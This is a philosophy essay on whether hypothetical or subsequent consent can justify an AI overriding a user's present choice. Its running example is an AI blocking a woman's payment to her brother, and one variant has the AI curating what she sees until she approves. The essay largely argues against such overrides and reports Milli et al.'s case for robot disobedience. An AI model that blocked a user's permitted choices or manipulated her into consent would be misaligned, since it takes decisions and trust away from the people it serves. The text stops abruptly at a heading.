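# Hypothetical and subsequent consent as justifications for AI overriding present choices

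## What does it mean to justify an override by consent that has not been given?

People normally need someone's permission before they interfere with her body or property. Sometimes they act without asking, or after she has refused, and defend themselves by appealing to consent she had not given when they acted. Moral philosophers have long discussed two forms of this defence. One appeals to hypothetical consent, which a person has not given but would give under stated conditions, such as being fully informed. The other appeals to subsequent consent, which a person gives after the act. Most of the discussion has been about doctors, parents and governments, but it now bears on AI systems that act on people's behalf, since such a system may judge that a user's decision is bad for her and be able to stop it.

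Suppose an AI manages a woman's accounts and can refuse payments. She tells it to put her savings into her brother's restaurant, and it blocks the transfer for her own good. Her instruction is her present choice, meaning what she decides now, with her current knowledge and values. The block is an override, meaning an act that prevents or replaces what a person has chosen, against her expressed will. Can we justify the block by saying that she would agree if she knew everything, or that she will approve afterwards?

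### What consent does

Consent is an act or attitude by which a person gives up a claim against being treated in a certain way. The philosopher David Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017) describes giving consent as the exercise of a normative power. If a woman lets her neighbour use her car and later complains that he used it, her complaint fails because she agreed. Enoch quotes the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, who writes that consent turns "a kidnapping into a Sunday drive, a battery into a football tackle". The bodily movements in each pair may be much the same, but they differ in whether anyone has been wronged.

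Consent is also limited to a particular act by a particular party, under some description of that act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes a man who agrees to a physician's touching him as part of a cancer examination but has not agreed to the same touch for any other purpose. When the woman handed over her accounts, she did consent to something, probably including a block on payments that look like fraud. It is a stretch to read that as consent to a veto over what she does for her family.

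The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism by three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, it happens without her consent, and the person interfering does it only because he believes it will benefit her. A person who doesn't know about the act has neither consented nor refused, so the act can meet the second condition without going against anything she has said. For example, a doctor acts paternalistically by keeping a grim diagnosis from a patient who never asked about it. An override is harder to justify because the person has said what she wants.

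### Why an AI that knew her values might still block the payment

An AI that has learned human values correctly would still face this problem, because people often choose things that serve their own values badly. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this formally. A human knows her own preferences, and a robot has to infer them from her orders. At each step she orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The chance that she orders a given action is proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is how good the action is by her own preferences and β is how erratic she is. When β is close to zero, she almost always orders the best action, and as β grows, her orders approach random picks.

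In Milli and colleagues' model, the best robot averages over the preferences a person might have, weighting each by how probable her past orders make it, and takes the action that scores highest on that average. They proved that, in expectation, this robot serves her at least as well as one that always obeys, and that the two behave alike only if she is perfectly rational. All of its advantage over the obedient robot comes from disobeying her. In the long run it follows her orders only when they are the best ones, and its advantage is largest with people who choose badly.

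The proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of what the woman might care about and how she errs. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model leaves out some of the things the person cares about disobeys more than it should, and can do worse than if it had simply obeyed, while a robot whose model includes unnecessary features errs towards obedience. An AI that represents the woman's interests as return and risk, and leaves out her brother, would class her instruction as a slip. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, and that until then designers should lean towards obedience.

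Developers now expect models to attend to the gap between what users ask for and what they care about. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, tells the model to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and to respect her right to decide matters in her own life. If she wants a bug fixed in a way the model thinks mistaken, it may object but should then fix it her way. OpenAI wrote in October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that its models need to understand human intentions and values beyond the specific instructions they receive, while staying faithful to human intent. Neither passage would permit the block. *Positive Alignment* (2026), on designing AI for human flourishing, lists the question of when a system may resist a user's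 stated preferences for the sake of her longer-term good as an open problem.

Milli and colleagues' result concerns welfare, in that the woman ends up with more of what she herself cares about. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972) helps explain why someone defending the block would need more than that. Dworkin found two lines of argument in John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher whose work is the starting point for most discussions of paternalism. The first is that interference usually does more harm than good. Dworkin thought this gives at most a presumption against paternalism, and a fairly weak one given how people actually choose. An AI that predicts well would weaken it further. The second is that choosing for oneself is good regardless of how wise the choice is, so coercing a person for her own good denies her standing as an independent agent. To someone who holds this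 view, proof that the restaurant was a bad investment is irrelevant.

Defenders of an override look for something that removes the person's complaint instead of outweighing it. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, reasons that if people have a presumptive right against coercion, and good results cannot defeat it, then a paternalist has to show that the presumption fails under certain conditions. Consent is the obvious candidate. Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, based her whole justification on actual consent, which she thought could come after the interference. Dworkin thought consent was the only acceptable way to mark out where paternalism is justified. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, adds a partly political reason. Liberals dislike restricting people for their own good, so they would rather justify a restriction they find attractive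 by the person's own agreement, even a late one, than make an exception for paternalism.

### The two arguments

Consent can relate to an act in several ways. One is prior consent, as when Odysseus has his men tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore whatever he says once he hears the Sirens. Dworkin thinks they are on fairly solid ground when they later refuse to untie him. If the woman had told the AI last year never to let her lend money to her family, whatever she said later, its block would resemble the sailors' refusal. Another is concurrent consent, given at the time of the act, as when a patient holds out her arm for the needle. If the woman had agreed to the block as it happened, there would have been nothing to override.

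Dworkin had subsequent consent in mind when he described a parent's restrictions on a child as a wager that the child will later see the sense in them. Van De Veer suggested calling hypothetical consent "atemporal", because the claim is that a person would agree if certain conditions held, whether or not they ever do. If she lives for another forty years and never agrees, a forecast of subsequent consent has turned out false, but a claim about hypothetical consent could still be true if nobody ever told her the relevant facts.

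Applied to the blocked payment, the defence from hypothetical consent goes:

1. Consent makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person.
2. The woman has not consented to the block, but she would if she were fully informed.
3. The fact that a person would consent under the right conditions makes an act permissible, as her actual consent would.
4. So the block is permissible.

The defence from subsequent consent goes:

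1. Consent makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person.
2. The woman refuses the block now, but she will consent to it later.
3. Consent that comes after an act makes the act permissible, as prior consent would.
4. So the block is permissible.

Each defence depends on its third premise, a moral claim that no amount of data about the woman can support. The second premises are predictions about her, and an AI with years of her messages and bank statements might get them right. Enoch sets out two standard objections to the third premise of the defence from hypothetical consent. The first is that a power to consent changes nothing if nobody has exercised it, and the second is that the reasons behind the imagined agreement, not the agreement itself, justify the override. He argues that both objections can sometimes be answered.

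In the second premise of the later-consent argument, it is also easy to replace "she will consent" with "she will be glad". Gladness and gratitude are forms of approval, a favourable attitude to what was done, which may fall short of consent. Chwang imagines a prankster who throws a man's bag into a river when, unknown to them both, a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. The owner can be delighted with the outcome without giving up his claim to payment for the ruined bag.

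### Mill's bridge and the restaurant

Nearly everyone who writes on this uses an example from Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross a bridge that is known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill held that anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, since liberty is doing what one desires, and "he does not desire to fall into the river". Mill does not mention consent here. Enoch uses a version of the case to illustrate hypothetical consent, since the man would have agreed or changed his plans had he known about the bridge. Chwang thinks subsequent consent explains the case well, because anyone can predict that the man will not mind once he hears why he was stopped. C. L. Ten, in the Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, thinks the seizure can be justified without later consent. Even if the man condemns it afterward, Ten says, the first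 seizure was justified so long as nobody knew at the time that he would object, but a second one would be wrong. All three accounts permit the first seizure, so the example cannot be used to choose between them.

Mill's bridge example also proves less than people sometimes think, because his next sentence restricts it to certain harm. Where there is only a danger, he wrote, nobody but the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Others should warn him but not stop him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too worked up to think.

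Discussions of overrides often conflate three different situations. In one, nobody can ask the person. An unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion, and doctors go ahead on the ground that she would agree if she could. They are not overriding her, because she has not refused. Enoch then changes the case so that the patient is a Christian Scientist with a deep religious commitment against transfusions. The medical benefit is the same, yet he is quite sure there is some moral difference between the two patients, though not sure that it settles what the doctor may do. Appeals to hypothetical consent are most persuasive in this situation, where the person has not expressed a refusal.

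In another case, the person has chosen but is mistaken about a fact, like the man at the bridge. Such a mistake does not always permit force. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on informed consent describes a competent patient who refuses an urgent operation because he misunderstands the medical facts, with no time left to convince him. Medical practice still forbids strapping him to the bed. Perhaps the difference is that the man at the bridge loses only a few minutes and can still cross once he has heard the warning, while the patient can no longer refuse the surgery once it is done.

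Some people know the facts and refuse anyway, such as a competent Jehovah's Witness who turns down blood on religious grounds. More information would not change her decision, so anyone who claims her hypothetical consent has to imagine her with different values. Soft and hard paternalists disagree about informed refusals. A soft paternalist would stop the man at the bridge only to find out whether he knows its condition, and would let him go on if he does. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then.

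Dworkin tried to narrow the gap between mistakes of fact and differences in value. He describes a driver who knows the injury statistics and still thinks fastening a seat belt is too much bother. Dworkin supposes that after a bad crash this man would admit that the bother had not been so great. So he too is wrong about the future, in this case about how he will judge it. Dworkin saw that this stretches the word "consequences" considerably, and he conceded that people are more reluctant to accept interference when the disagreement is about values. The worry is larger with an AI, because a system that was good at forecasting people's later feelings could recast many disagreements about what matters as mistakes of fact.

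The blocked payment case has several variants, depending on what the woman knows and what happens next. In variant (a), she does not know that the restaurant will close because the landlord will not renew its lease, and she would not send the money if she knew. This variant is the closest to Mill's bridge example, except that there is time to warn her. Mill's argument therefore justifies holding the payment only until the AI has messaged her and she has answered.

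In variant (b), she has read the accounts and knows she will probably lose the money. She still wants to invest because he is her brother and she would rather be poorer than refuse him. She isn't missing any fact that would change her mind.

Variant (c) starts like (b), but the AI blocks the payment and over the next few months persuades her that it was right to. It talks the decision over with her, chooses which stories about failed restaurants she sees, and opens every monthly statement with the amount she still has. By spring she says she is glad it stopped her, but she may be glad only because the AI has changed the standards she judges by, in which case her approval is induced.

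## Does the fact that someone would consent give anyone permission to act?

The defence from hypothetical consent depends on its third premise, that if a person would consent under the right conditions, others may act as though she had. The best-known attack on that idea comes from political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if each of them temporarily forgot their own talents, tastes and ambitions. He called this imaginary situation the original position and argued that the people in it would choose two principles, one guaranteeing everyone equal basic liberties and the other allowing inequalities only where they benefit the worst off. In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who wrote on paternalism) supposed for the sake of argument that Rawls was right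 about what they would choose, then asked why their choice should matter to anyone living in an actual society.

Ronald Dworkin observed that an actual contract is in itself a strong reason to hold someone to a bargain, even if she misjudged her own interests when she signed it. A contract she would have signed gives others no such reason, because it is "no contract at all".

Ronald Dworkin gives the example of two poker players who discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is one card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because he knows he is about to win. The first player can correctly say that his opponent would have agreed to this rule if they had discussed it beforehand. But Dworkin thinks this is only a vivid way of saying that throwing in the hand is obviously fair. If the winning player could rebut the claim about fairness, he would not also have to answer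 the claim that he would have agreed. He might also have agreed only because he badly wanted to play and would have given in on anything. In that case, he can admit that he would have agreed and say he was lucky that nobody raised the issue.

Timing also matters, because someone who would have consented earlier may not consent now. Suppose a man does not know on Monday that his painting is valuable, and would sell it for $100. If someone had offered him that on Monday, they would own the painting. But nobody did, and on Tuesday he learns what it is worth, so no court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

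Someone defending the blocked payment might object that the painting case is different, because the owner on Monday knows too little, whereas the woman whose agreement the AI imagines knows more than the real one. The extra knowledge affects how good the imagined decision is, but it does not make it the real woman's decision. It gives the AI a stronger reason to think that the block will do her good, but that reason concerns her welfare, and the imagined agreement adds nothing to it, as in the poker game.

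Ronald Dworkin allowed one kind of exception. A doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, has every reason to think he would agree to a transfusion, and gives him one. Later the man, perhaps after a religious conversion, condemns the doctor. The man's hypothetical consent is important to the doctor's defence because it shows which way he was inclined at the time, in the circumstances the doctor faced. He lost nothing by not being asked, since he would have said yes. The woman with the restaurant does not fit this exception, because at the time she was inclined to send the money and had said so.

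### Why consent has to be given

Enoch explains the objection in terms of normative powers, which are abilities to change what people may or must do by an act of one's own. A person who makes a promise creates a duty for herself, and a person who submits a dispute to an arbitrator may give the arbitrator the power to create further duties for her. Consent is also a normative power, and such powers take effect only when people use them. Enoch compares appealing to hypothetical consent with telling a thirsty person that there would have been water in other circumstances. Similarly, a judge who would have signed a search warrant has not authorised the search.

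People have an understandable reason to want consent to work this way. A car's owner wants to decide who drives it. If a correct forecast of her answer gave the same permission as her answer, whoever forecast best would control the car, and she could lose that control without doing anything. A machine that predicted her perfectly would have every permission she would ever have been willing to grant, without ever needing to ask her.

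Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, calls the objection the standard indictment because so many philosophers accept it, and examines how far it applies. Suppose a man weeds a garden unasked, then demands $25 from the owner because she would have agreed to that price. Even if he is right, he has no claim to the money. Stark concludes that only actual consent authorizes coercion.

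On Stark's view, hypothetical consent can still justify a principle without licensing anyone to enforce it. If suitably idealised people would agree to the principle, each real person has a reason to follow it of her own accord. Most moral rules need no more justification than this. Nobody thinks the duty not to hurt people binds only those who have agreed to it. But having a reason to do something is different from being willing to do it. Stark points out that a patient who undergoes surgery against her will has not had it voluntarily, however good her reasons for having it were.

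So the AI can tell the woman that she would agree if she knew everything. This may give her a reason to cancel the payment, but on Stark's account it does not give the AI permission to cancel it for her.

### The Transitivity Argument

Suppose a defender of hypothetical consent found some way round the point about powers. Enoch raises a second worry, that the imagined agreement is idle even where the override is justified. He calls his version the Transitivity Argument. Applied to an unconscious patient who needs blood, it goes:

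1. The doctor may give the transfusion in virtue of the fact that the patient would consent if she were conscious.
2. She would consent in virtue of certain underlying reasons, for instance that she wants to go on living.
3. The in-virtue-of relation is transitive: if A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. So the doctor may give the transfusion in virtue of her underlying reasons.
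5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the transfusion.

The defender of hypothetical consent accepts line 1. To reject line 2, he would have to hold that the patient would consent in virtue of nothing. Enoch finds this especially implausible here because the defender has chosen, out of infinitely many imaginary situations, the one in which she is awake, well informed or rational. Presumably he chose it because she would respond better there to the considerations that matter.

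Line 3 is harder to assess, because "in virtue of" can mean different things. Suppose the patient would agree only because she has heard, wrongly, that the hospital pays people who accept blood. Her belief would cause her to agree but would not be a reason for the transfusion. Line 2 would then describe a causal link and line 1 a moral one, and it is doubtful that the two together support line 3. Enoch mostly sets such cases aside. He grants the argument as far as line 4, where the patient's reasons are good ones, and attacks the step to line 5.

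Thomson (1990) had reached much the same conclusion in *The Realm of Rights*. A tree has crushed the leg of a man called David, who is unconscious and will live only if a doctor cuts it off immediately. If David is a committed Christian Scientist, Thomson thinks the doctor may not operate, but she argues that what he would say if he were awake cannot explain this. Hypothetical consent is not sufficient for permission, because a man might be willing to have his throat slit out of a mad belief that he killed Cock Robin, and nobody may slit it. It is not necessary either, because David, shaken awake, might be in too much pain to think and might refuse. The operation is permissible because David will live only if the doctor proceeds, and nothing about him morally outweighs this. His hypothetical consent is an "epiphenomenon", a by-product that plays no part in justifying the operation.

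Thomson's two counterexamples seem weaker than her general point. Even if the man with the Cock Robin delusion actually consented, out loud and in writing, it would still be wrong to slit his throat. Likewise, a refusal that David screamed in confusion might not bind the doctor. These cases show that consent, actual or hypothetical, has to meet certain standards before it counts. Arthur Kuflik gave a different reply in a chapter of *The Ethics of Consent* (Miller and Wertheimer 2010). As Enoch reports it, Kuflik said that hypothetical consent could matter morally even if it were neither necessary nor sufficient for any particular moral status, just as heavy rain is neither necessary nor sufficient for a flood but still affects whether one happens.

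Thomson's suspicion about political theorists is more troubling for an AI. Theorists say that a rule is just because people would agree to it. When someone points out that real people might be too confused or envious to agree, the theorists ask instead what clear-headed people free of envy would agree to. Thomson says they answer this by working out what is to everyone's real advantage, in which case the advantage is what justifies the rule. An AI could reason in the same way, from "the block is good for her" to "she would agree if she were thinking clearly" to "the block is permissible", and the middle step would add nothing to the justification.

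Enoch combines the worry about powers and the worry about idleness into a dilemma. He borrows a distinction from Waldron's *Theoretical Foundations of Liberalism* (1987) between theories that use consent to show that a person's will is engaged and theories that use it to show that she has certain reasons. If hypothetical consent is meant to show something about her will, it fails, because it shows only what her will would have been. If it is meant to show that she has good reasons, the Transitivity Argument applies fully, because those reasons can justify the act without her hypothetical consent. A successful defence has to connect the imagined agreement to her actual will closely enough that her reasons cannot simply replace that agreement.

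### Many reasons for the same consent

Enoch replies to the step from line 4 to line 5 with a comparison to the sciences. Biological facts hold in virtue of chemical facts, and chemical facts in virtue of physical ones. By the reasoning of the Transitivity Argument, chemistry would then explain nothing in biology, which is absurd. For example, materials with quite different physical structures may all be soluble in water. If any of those structures would have had the same effect in an organism, the best explanation of the effect is that the material is soluble, because the particular structure makes no difference.

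When a woman consents to lend her car, the borrower has the same permission, within limits, whether she does it out of kindness or because she wants a favour later. Hypothetical consent might also give the same permission whatever the reason behind it. The unconscious patient might have agreed to the transfusion because she feared death, because she always obeys doctors, or because she wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may proceed in all of these cases, but not where she would have refused, then what the permitted cases have in common is that she would have agreed. Enoch adds that her reasons and the doctor's can differ. Her joy in living is a reason for her to accept the transfusion, while the doctor's permission may come only from the fact that she would accept it.

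He says this only makes the reply possible. Whether it succeeds depends on what a particular theory asks us to imagine. The reply works well for "if she had been conscious" and "if he had known about the bridge", because it doesn't matter why the man would have changed his route. It works less well for "if she had been rational", at least where being rational means responding to good reasons, because then the question already concerns her reasons. An AI can use this as a practical test of its own claims, since the woman could decide either way on learning one specific fact, but a claim about what she would do if she were sensible may allow no answer except the AI's own.

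The comparison with chemistry addresses the worry that hypothetical consent makes no difference. Enoch still has to explain how it could stand in for a power that nobody has used, so he asks when theorists may replace a real thing with an imagined one. Someone might define red things as things that look red, discover that white walls look red under red light, and change the definition to things that look red in normal light. Enoch says such a change is legitimate when the reason for making it fits the reason for wanting the original definition. Replacing real water with imagined water is plainly illegitimate, because people want water to relieve thirst and imagined water can't do that. Enoch therefore asks why actual consent matters in a given case, and whether hypothetical consent can serve the same concern. He expects different answers in different cases.

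### Five patients

To find out why consent matters, Enoch expands his comparison of two unconscious patients into five cases. In each, a blood transfusion would save the patient's life.

Enoch compares five patients who need blood. One is a conscious Christian Scientist who refuses it on religious grounds, and another is a conscious man who refuses it because he is terrified of needles. Two more are unconscious and have said nothing, but would refuse if awake, one for each of these reasons. The fifth is unconscious and would gladly agree. Enoch judges that the doctor may treat the fifth patient and the unconscious man who fears needles. He is unsure about the other three, but he is quite sure that treating the Christian Scientist is more troubling than treating the man who fears needles, whether they are conscious or not.

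That last judgment cannot be explained by what the unconscious patients would say if awake, since both would refuse, or by what they would say if rational. Suppose that, if rational, the man would lose his fear and the woman would lose her faith, so that both would consent. The moral difference between the two cases would remain. Enoch thinks it would remain even if the woman would be happy about the transfusion afterwards, which suggests that later approval does not fully explain when treatment is permissible.

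Enoch's own explanation is that the two refusals differ in depth. The anxious man probably experiences his fear as something that happens to him and that he would like to be without, while the Christian Scientist regards her faith as part of who she is. Enoch makes this more precise with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of higher-order desires, or desires about one's own desires. Both patients want, perhaps equally strongly, to avoid the transfusion. She also wants to have that desire and to act on it, whereas he may wish that his love of life would win. Giving her the blood is therefore an assault on her self in a way that giving it to him is not. If the anxious man faints, the doctor's main problem goes away because nobody has to hold him down any more, but if the Christian Scientist faints, a large part of the problem remains.

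This reopens the Transitivity Argument, because the patient's deep commitments might fully explain why the doctor should hold back, with her hypothetical consent adding nothing. Enoch answers that the particular commitment does not matter, since a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse has the same claim on the doctor. The doctor holds back because this patient would refuse and respecting that is a way of respecting her autonomy, not because the doctor treats Christian Science doctrine as a reason.

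Enoch also tries to separate the two explanations with the case of a weak-willed Christian Scientist, who believes as seriously as anyone but who, facing death, would give in and ask for blood. Suppose this patient is unconscious. The doctor should hold back if his deep commitments decide the matter, but proceed if his hypothetical consent does. Enoch finds the right answer unclear. The case seems to him to differ both from that of the firm believer and from that of someone with no religious objection, and he takes this as a sign that commitments and hypothetical consent both count. That is not much evidence, and he says he hardly minds any more which explanation wins, since defenders of hypothetical consent get most of what they want either way. The question matters more for an AI, because a system that is good at forecasting people's answers would predict that this man says yes, and might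 have no information about the faith he would be betraying.

### Who decides, and whether the result is hers

Enoch first treats autonomy as living by one's own deep commitments, which he calls non-alienation. He then describes a dinner at which his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass him the salt. He explains that he understands the medical facts, that it is his body, and that he would like the salt. If she still refuses, she infringes on his autonomy, even though he has no deep commitment to salty food, because she denies him the last word on something that is his to decide. Enoch calls this concern sovereignty.

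Hypothetical consent can support non-alienation but not sovereignty. Treating a person as she would wish under conditions that bring out her deep commitments and filter out the desires she disowns keeps her life recognisably her own. (Which conditions do that, and how much they may change her, needs separate treatment.) But if the decision about the salt is Enoch's and he has made it, it is irrelevant that he would have decided differently in another situation. Enoch thinks philosophers felt torn about hypothetical consent because they had not separated these two concerns.

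The distinction explains why the patients' cases differ. Treating the anxious man while he is conscious and refusing violates his sovereignty. When he is unconscious, he is not exercising any say, so there is little to object to. Treating the conscious Christian Scientist violates both her sovereignty and her deep commitments, and treating her while she is unconscious still violates her commitments. The distinction also explains why nobody accepts hypothetical consent to sex after a refusal, since having the final say matters so much there. Enoch extends this to political authority, where he thinks sovereignty is central too.

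Enoch's account may also solve a puzzle that Thomson wrote she could not explain. She noticed, thanks to the philosopher Mark Johnston, that if David is unconscious and has merely been flirting with Christian Science, the doctor may operate. If he is conscious, in full possession of his faculties, and refuses because of the same passing flirtation, the doctor may not. Enoch's explanation would be that the flirtation is too shallow to count under non-alienation in either case, but the conscious David has made a decision that is his to make.

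Hypothetical consent is weakest when an AI needs it to justify an override, because the person has already made a choice and her sovereignty is at stake. Medical ethics treats actual decisions in much the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on informed consent, the requirement to obtain consent holds even when the treatment would help the patient, her physicians recommend it, and she had repeatedly agreed to it before changing her mind. If consent she gave no longer counts after she withdraws it, it is hard to see how consent she never gave could justify overriding her refusal.

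This does not settle how much weight sovereignty has. Thomson thinks the conscious flirt's refusal means the doctor may not proceed. Enoch says treating the conscious anxious man may be permissible, though he isn't sure. They can agree that the doctor overrides the patient's sovereignty and still disagree about whether saving a life justifies doing so. But neither can say that hypothetical consent restores that sovereignty.

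Enoch allows that someone who corrects an apparent mistake in a composer's score may be respecting her sovereignty, because the correction carries out the decision she made. But if she is there and insists that she wants the odd note, anyone who changes it can at most claim to serve her deeper commitments. On the same ground, the AI could correct an extra zero in the woman's payment, but it would have to put the zero back if she said she had meant it.

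Broström and Johansson (2007), in *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?*, reach a similar conclusion about medical practice. When patients cannot decide for themselves, a common rule tells a relative or doctor to choose as the patient would have chosen. Defenders of the rule usually say it protects the patient's autonomy. Broström and Johansson ask whether each reason for letting people make their own choices still holds when the choice is hypothetical. Many people enjoy deciding, but a patient in a permanent vegetative state cannot. A person is responsible for what she chooses, which may be good for her, but she is not responsible for a decision merely because she would have made it. People tend to know their own interests better than anyone else available, but a relative who guesses at their choice has only the relative's knowledge.

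Broström and Johansson argue against the idea that, if deciding for oneself is good in itself, an accurate guess at what someone would decide captures some of that good. A small change can destroy a value entirely, they argue, just as singing almost in tune is often unbearable even though singing in tune may be lovely. They also note that when someone decides for a competent patient, even as she would have decided herself, most people see paternalism rather than a weaker form of respect for her autonomy.

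They set aside the sense of autonomy in which decisions should follow a person's deepest values, so their argument does not refute Enoch's point about non-alienation. Better prediction could weaken only one of the reasons they list, the one about knowledge. If an AI that knew the woman's interests better than she does chose for her, she would still lose the experience of choosing and her responsibility for the choice.

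### When hypothetical consent is only evidence

Hypothetical consent can play a more modest role despite all of these objections. A Christian can treat what Jesus would do as good evidence about what is right without believing that an act is right because Jesus would do it. Similarly, Enoch says, the fact that someone would consent might be evidence that an act is permissible without being what makes it so. This could be useful when it is easier to guess the person's answer than to weigh all their reasons directly. Low-stakes cases may work this way, as when a passenger gently wakes a sleeping stranger at the last stop because she thinks the stranger would want this.

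The only thing Enoch thinks hypothetical consent could plausibly be evidence of is a person's deep commitments. If he is right, a forecast that the woman would agree is evidence that the block fits what she cares about most. The AI might reasonably use that evidence to decide whether to raise the matter with her. But using it to justify the block means claiming again that the block is good for her, or true to her, and a person who thinks the choice is hers to make has already rejected that claim as irrelevant.

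Even as evidence, a forecast of consent can be about the wrong thing. Enoch mentions a case from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil in which a colleague who is away would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. The prediction that he would say yes is correct, but it is no evidence that he is content for you to take the book without asking. Many people may feel this way about a machine with access to their money. The woman might agree to a pause on large transfers if the AI proposed it, but be furious to discover that the AI had paused them without asking her.

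### The lease and the brother

Variant (a) is the most favorable of the three to hypothetical consent. In it, the woman does not know that the restaurant is losing its lease. The only imagined change is that she learns this fact, so Enoch's reply to the Transitivity Argument applies. Nobody needs to know why she would change her mind. Her hypothetical consent also fits her deep commitments, since she wants to help her brother and the money would not help him for long.

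Her sovereignty is a separate question, because she has given an instruction about her own savings. Some philosophers would give the instruction little weight because she gave it in ignorance. Taylor's *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* rejects the general claim that ignorance or false beliefs make people's decisions less autonomous. If Taylor is right, sending the money is as much her own decision as it would be if the lease were secure. The AI then cannot treat it as less than a choice, though it can still treat it as a choice she would want to revisit.

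The AI also has no need to guess. *Rights and Wronging* counts hypothetical consent and dissent only where actual consent or dissent can't reasonably be obtained, meaning that nobody can ask permissibly and with little burden on either side. For example, doctors who could easily ask a conscious, capable patient for consent, but don't, have no authorisation to give her blood. The AI can ask the user in a second, so hypothetical consent adds nothing to the case for the brief hold that Mill's argument already allowed. Even that hold intrudes slightly on her sovereignty, and the AI has to defend it on the ground that the intrusion is small, not that she agreed to it. If she replies that she knows how her message sounds and wants to send it anyway, the AI's forecast was wrong, and in any case her answer replaces it.

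In variant (b), where she has read the accounts and wants to pay regardless, the defence fails at its second premise. Only a woman who cared less about her brother would agree to the block, and she endorses her care for him and would not want to lose it. Blocking the payment is then like giving blood to the conscious Christian Scientist, because it overrules her decision and goes against a commitment she lives by.

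The facts of (b) also fit a different woman, though. Suppose she dreads her brother's phone calls, gives in to him every time, and has told friends for years that she wishes she could say no. Her urge to pay would then resemble the fear of needles. Blocking the payment would fit her deeper commitments, and Enoch's account implies that it would wrong her less than it would wrong a woman who is simply devoted to her brother. An AI that knew her well might be right about all of this.

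It would still be overruling her about her own money. Enoch considers a weak-willed Christian Scientist who is conscious and asks for blood, against everything he believes. It seems clear that the doctor should give it, though Enoch is not certain why. The reason may be the value of staying alive, the falsity of the doctrine, or the patient's sovereignty. If it is sovereignty, an actual request overrides a deep commitment, and the woman who gives in to her brother is entitled to have her payment go through. If it is the value of staying alive, her case is more open, because no comparable good depends on her sending the money.

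Enoch also warns that his account concerns the ethics of dealings between individuals, and he can see why nobody would want the state to diagnose which of its citizens' desires are truly theirs. A company that runs the same financial assistant for millions of customers would be making the same diagnosis, though it is not a state. The guilty sister and the devoted one type the same instruction, so they look the same from outside.

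## How much may the imagined person differ from the real one?

Every appeal to hypothetical consent imagines a changed person, because the real one has not agreed. Philosophers call this change idealisation. They ask what an improved version of her, perhaps better informed or more rational, would want. The change can be as small as learning one fact about a lease, or so large that the imagined woman has little in common with the real one. The more an AI may change about her, the easier it is to find a version who agrees to have her choice blocked, and the harder it is to say that the agreement is hers.

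### More information

The weakest condition adds one missing fact to what the woman knows, such as the lost lease in variant (a), and changes nothing else about her. Once the AI told her that fact, she would probably agree to the block within the hour. In variant (b) there is no fact to add, so this condition does not support the AI's block.

Giving the imagined person full information changes her much more. The idea comes from theories of well-being, which try to explain what makes a life good for the person living it. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind many of them: the ends by which we judge someone's life must not be completely alien to her own. But people often want things out of ignorance, so these theories count only what she would want if she knew everything relevant. Norlin (1995), reviewing a paper by the philosopher Connie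 Rosati, explains that the person would have to comprehend her situation and the ways her life might go, in imagination as well as intellectually. She would have to grasp what it is like to be seventy-four and short of rent, and to have refused her brother when he begged, not just read a table of restaurant failures.

In variant (a), this woman presumably still keeps the money. In variant (b), her answer is uncertain again, even though she had already seen every figure. She might find poverty in old age worse than she had pictured and agree to the block, or find the quarrel with her brother worse and send twice as much. The AI cannot settle this as it could the question about the lease, because no message it could write would give her that kind of knowledge.

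Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argued that the whole approach is unworkable, partly because what some lives are like depends on not knowing the others. Suppose it has never occurred to the woman that she could refuse her brother. A version of her who had tried refusal and forty other lives could no longer learn what it is like never to have considered it. A defender might imagine her living each life in turn, forgetting it before the next, and remembering them all at the end. Sobel doubted that anyone who had been through this would be a reliable judge, or even sane. He added that a vastly better informed self might regard the actual person's life much as we regard life after severe brain damage, and might prefer that it end. The forum post *Against Utilitarianism* discusses Sobel's paper in connection with coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that a powerful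 AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

Rosati's objection, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), is about the imagined person's authority. As Norlin reports, she argues that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Taking in so much information would change what the woman notices and enjoys, and the person she became might seem to her a stranger whose opinions she has no reason to adopt. Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* describes another part of Rosati's case. Full-information accounts identify a person with her present motives and then improve her knowledge, which leaves no proper place for the question of what kind of person to be. People have ideals that conflict with their motives, like the guilty sister, who gives in to her brother every time and hates doing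 so.

Beaulieu replies that such ideals can count among a person's motives. If so, the informed version of the guilty sister keeps her wish to be able to say no, and may well agree to the block, while the informed version of the devoted sister has no such wish. This seems a fair reply to the complaint about ideals. It is a much weaker reply to the objection that the informed person would be a stranger, since enough added experience might remove the ideals too.

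### Asking the informed self for advice

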